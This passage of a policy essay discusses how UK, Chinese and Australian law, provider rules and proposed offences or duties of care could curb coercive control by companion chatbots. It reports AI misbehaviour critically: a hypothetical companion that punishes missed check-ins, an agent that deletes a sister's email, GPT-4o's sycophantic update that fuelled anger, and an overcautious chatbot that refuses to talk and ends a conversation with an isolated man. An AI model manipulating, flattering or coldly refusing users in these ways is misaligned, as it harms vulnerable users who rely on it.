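China's draft rules, published in December 2025, went further than any of these American laws in protecting adults. They barred providers from aiming to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them dependent. They also required an easy way to leave, a reminder after two hours of continuous use and advance notice when a provider withdrew a feature. But the draft also called for providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, which would involve the kind of monitoring that makes pattern detection intrusive.

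According to Fraser and colleagues, Australia's industry code requires complaint systems, annual compliance reports and dedicated safety staff, with penalties of up to 49.9 million Australian dollars. But it contains few explicit rules about how a companion chatbot treats its user, although the regulator could add some through guidance.

### The gap in UK online safety law

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 does not cover some of the chatbots most relevant to coercive control. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it does not connect users with each other, search several websites or databases, or generate pornography. McGlynn and colleagues give Replika as an example of a service that neither lets users share its output nor provides search results.

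The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to close this gap. The government's consultation on how to use it runs from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027 and also covers tools that act on a user's behalf. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator, could fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

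The focus on illegal content limits what this reform could do for Maya. If Leo's messages are not an offence because section 76 requires a personal connection, they will probably not count as illegal content either, leaving the same gap in the regulation as in the criminal law.

Another power, in *Part 3 Online safety etc*, which amends the Online Safety Act, allows ministers to make providers keep children away from specified internet services or functions. Ministers might use it to keep children from using romantic companion chatbots, but they could not use it to require providers to change how those chatbots treat adults.

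### What providers tell their own models

OpenAI's rules for its models are in some ways closer to the six duties than the laws are. In its Model Spec, a public document on how the models should behave, OpenAI tells them to respect users' ties to other people. Fraser and colleagues note that the company also treats emotional reliance on the chatbot as a risk, alongside psychosis and suicide, and they consider its approach to relationships the most sophisticated so far. For users aged 13 to 17, the December 2025 version rules out immersive romantic roleplay and requires the model to encourage support from family, friends and professionals.

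McGlynn and colleagues found that "root-level" rules, which no developer or user can change, protect children, while rules relevant to coercive control have a lower status and are easier to override. One such rule is that the model should not engage in gratuitous abuse "unless explicitly instructed to do so". That exception makes sense for a novelist who needs dialogue for a violent husband, but it could also excuse a persona that abuses the user. McGlynn and colleagues want rules on coercive control to have the same status as child safety rules. That could work if the rule prohibited the model from controlling the user but still allowed it to write about control.

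Under Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, and it should help those who seek emotional support from it find other support too. This standard respects adults' choices, but it is harder to test than a rule about farewells, because someone who has lost touch with everyone else may sincerely endorse relying on a chatbot.

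Character.AI's published policies ban grooming and harassment by users, but McGlynn and colleagues found no public document governing the model's own part in abusive roleplay. Users therefore can't learn from these policies how the chatbot is allowed to treat them.

Publishing rules also does not guarantee that a chatbot will follow them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, because training on users' feedback had overwhelmed the safeguards against sycophancy. Providers should therefore publish test results with their rules. A law would have to require this, since a company can change a voluntary policy.

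### The offence of dangerous deployment

McGlynn and colleagues have drafted the criminal offence they recommend. A person or company would commit it by deploying a chatbot that carries a substantial risk of generating any of the following:

- content that causes or contributes to serious physical or psychological harm to a user;
- certain illegal sexual images;
- simulated sexual activity without consent or with a child under 13;
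- content that helps or encourages a user to commit a serious offence listed in the Online Safety Act.

"Deploy" would include creating or supplying a chatbot, and the offence would continue for as long as the chatbot remained available. The maximum penalty would be five years in prison. Victims could also sue for damages, including for anxiety.

This avoids most of the obstacles in section 76. The prosecution would not need to prove an intimate relationship, identify a human abuser or show what a manager intended. The provider would have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps. In deciding this, a court could consider its pre-release testing, phased launch, age checks, policy enforcement and later corrections. Results from the six tests would be obvious evidence for either side.

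The draft is unclear about who must prove what. Its text requires the accused to "prove" that they took reasonable steps, but under the explanation they need only produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The second version is fairer for an offence that could carry five years in prison.

"Substantial risk" would also need a definition. If 1 in 1,000 users comes to serious harm, an app with a million users is almost certain to harm someone, while one with 100 users has about a 10 per cent chance. The same product could therefore be legal at launch but become criminal as it gains users. A court could look at the risk to each user instead, but then a rare harm affecting thousands of people might not count.

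The offence also applies to content, which excludes Leo's silence after a missed check-in and an agent's decision to delete an email from Maya's sister. To cover coercive control properly, the draft should refer to what a chatbot does as well as what it generates. Even then, it would not cover a user who had lost her independence but suffered no serious physical or psychological harm.

The House of Lords approved a different chatbot offence on 18 March 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron complains that a child trapped by a chatbot has "nowhere to turn", because Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints and police see no perpetrator to pursue. The Lords' version would have required companies to assess and reduce risks before release, with up to five years in prison for breaches. But for adult users, it would have covered only content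 promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), so it would not have covered Leo.

The government opposed the Lords' offence. In April, the minister Sarah Jones told MPs that regulation was "a more effective and proportionate tool than the criminal law", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). She added that regulation would apply to foreign companies and to products the Lords' version missed, such as chatbot toys. The government's December announcement mentions only the power to regulate.

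Jones makes a good case for starting with regulation. A regulator can order a company to switch off a feature while researchers are still working out how much harm it does, whereas a prosecutor has to prove guilt. The criminal offence would be more useful against a provider that knew its companion was punishing people and refused to stop. But the regulation now under consultation could replace the offence in a case like Maya's only if it covered more than illegal content.

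### A general duty of care

Fraser and colleagues think lists of specific risks will never be enough. They propose a general duty of care, which would require providers of companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They base this on an imbalance of power, since a provider profits from a user's reliance and controls the companion, while the user can do little except leave. Other areas of law already impose stronger obligations on people who benefit from someone else's reliance.

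A general duty could cover tactics that nobody had listed. Suppose a law bans chatbots from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and a provider has its chatbot leave stories unfinished at bedtime instead. The provider would have complied with the specific rule, but under a general duty a court could still ask whether it had taken reasonable care of users who were losing sleep. Fraser and colleagues say that following a checklist should not by itself satisfy the duty.

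Companies would reasonably object that they could not tell in advance what the law required. Fraser and colleagues accept that there would be pressure to spell the duty out, and say that similar pressure turned Britain's plans for a broad online duty of care into fairly specific rules. They suggest that regulators and companies could develop guidance together, and that familiar legal ideas such as reasonableness could limit the duty, but they leave the details for later work.

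Fines and criminal charges should depend on specific duties that a company can test, such as the ban on punishing missed check-ins. The general duty would work better as a basis for compensation or an order to change a product, because nobody would go to prison under an uncertain rule. It would need to cover psychological harm explicitly, or English users might still have to prove a recognised illness.

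### Adults who want a jealous companion

Some adults will want what these duties restrict. Fraser and colleagues stress that companion chatbots often complement human relationships, and that intense users are not necessarily lonely or socially deficient. A law that treated every attachment to a chatbot as a sign of a problem would be insulting and would probably drive people to products with fewer safeguards.

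The duties restrict the provider's product and leave users free to talk to it for as long as they like. They could also let users opt in to some behavior. An adult might switch on a clearly fictional jealous character, provided that one plain request switched it off, and a person who wants a reminder every evening could have one. The exemption for fiction should end when the character starts to control the user's real life, for example by punishing the user for having lunch with a real friend.

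This line will sometimes take away a feature that a user sincerely wants. A woman may enjoy a companion that tells her to account for her lunch break, and may see no harm in it. Overriding her choice is justified because the provider cannot easily distinguish her from a user who obeys out of fear, and that user could lose her friends, which is a greater harm than losing one feature. That argument is much weaker for expressions of affection such as "I missed you", which the law should leave alone unless the chatbot uses them to stop someone leaving.

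Changing a companion chatbot can cause harm. Fraser and colleagues describe the backlash and emotional loss when OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's display of emotion and personality, and similar results when Replika tried to reduce overdependence. A provider should therefore remove the controlling behaviour but keep the character's name, memories and manner as far as possible. It should also tell users what it is changing and why, so that they do not mistake a sudden change in tone for rejection.

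### Safeguards that leave someone alone

Safety rules can also make chatbots refuse to talk. A man might tell his companion chatbot at three in the morning that it is his only friend. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss emotional dependence, suggests he call someone he trusts and ends the conversation. It has avoided claiming that only it understands him, but he has nobody to call, and the refusal might feel to him much like Leo's silence.

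OpenAI's measures are meant to move a user in trouble towards safer support. They include switching severely distressed users to a less emotive model, alerting parents when a child is in acute distress, and possibly involving emergency services if the parents cannot help. Fraser and colleagues find this promising but report that OpenAI itself says the difficulty is detecting distress reliably and automating the right response. Switching to a colder model by mistake could hurt someone who had only confided that he was lonely.

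Providers should also test the chatbot in simulated conversations with an isolated user. It should keep listening, avoid presenting itself as a replacement for other people and suggest a next step the user could manage, such as a helpline or a local group. The provider should then check whether real users who receive such replies contact anyone, because they may remain isolated even if the chatbot recommends human company in every conversation.
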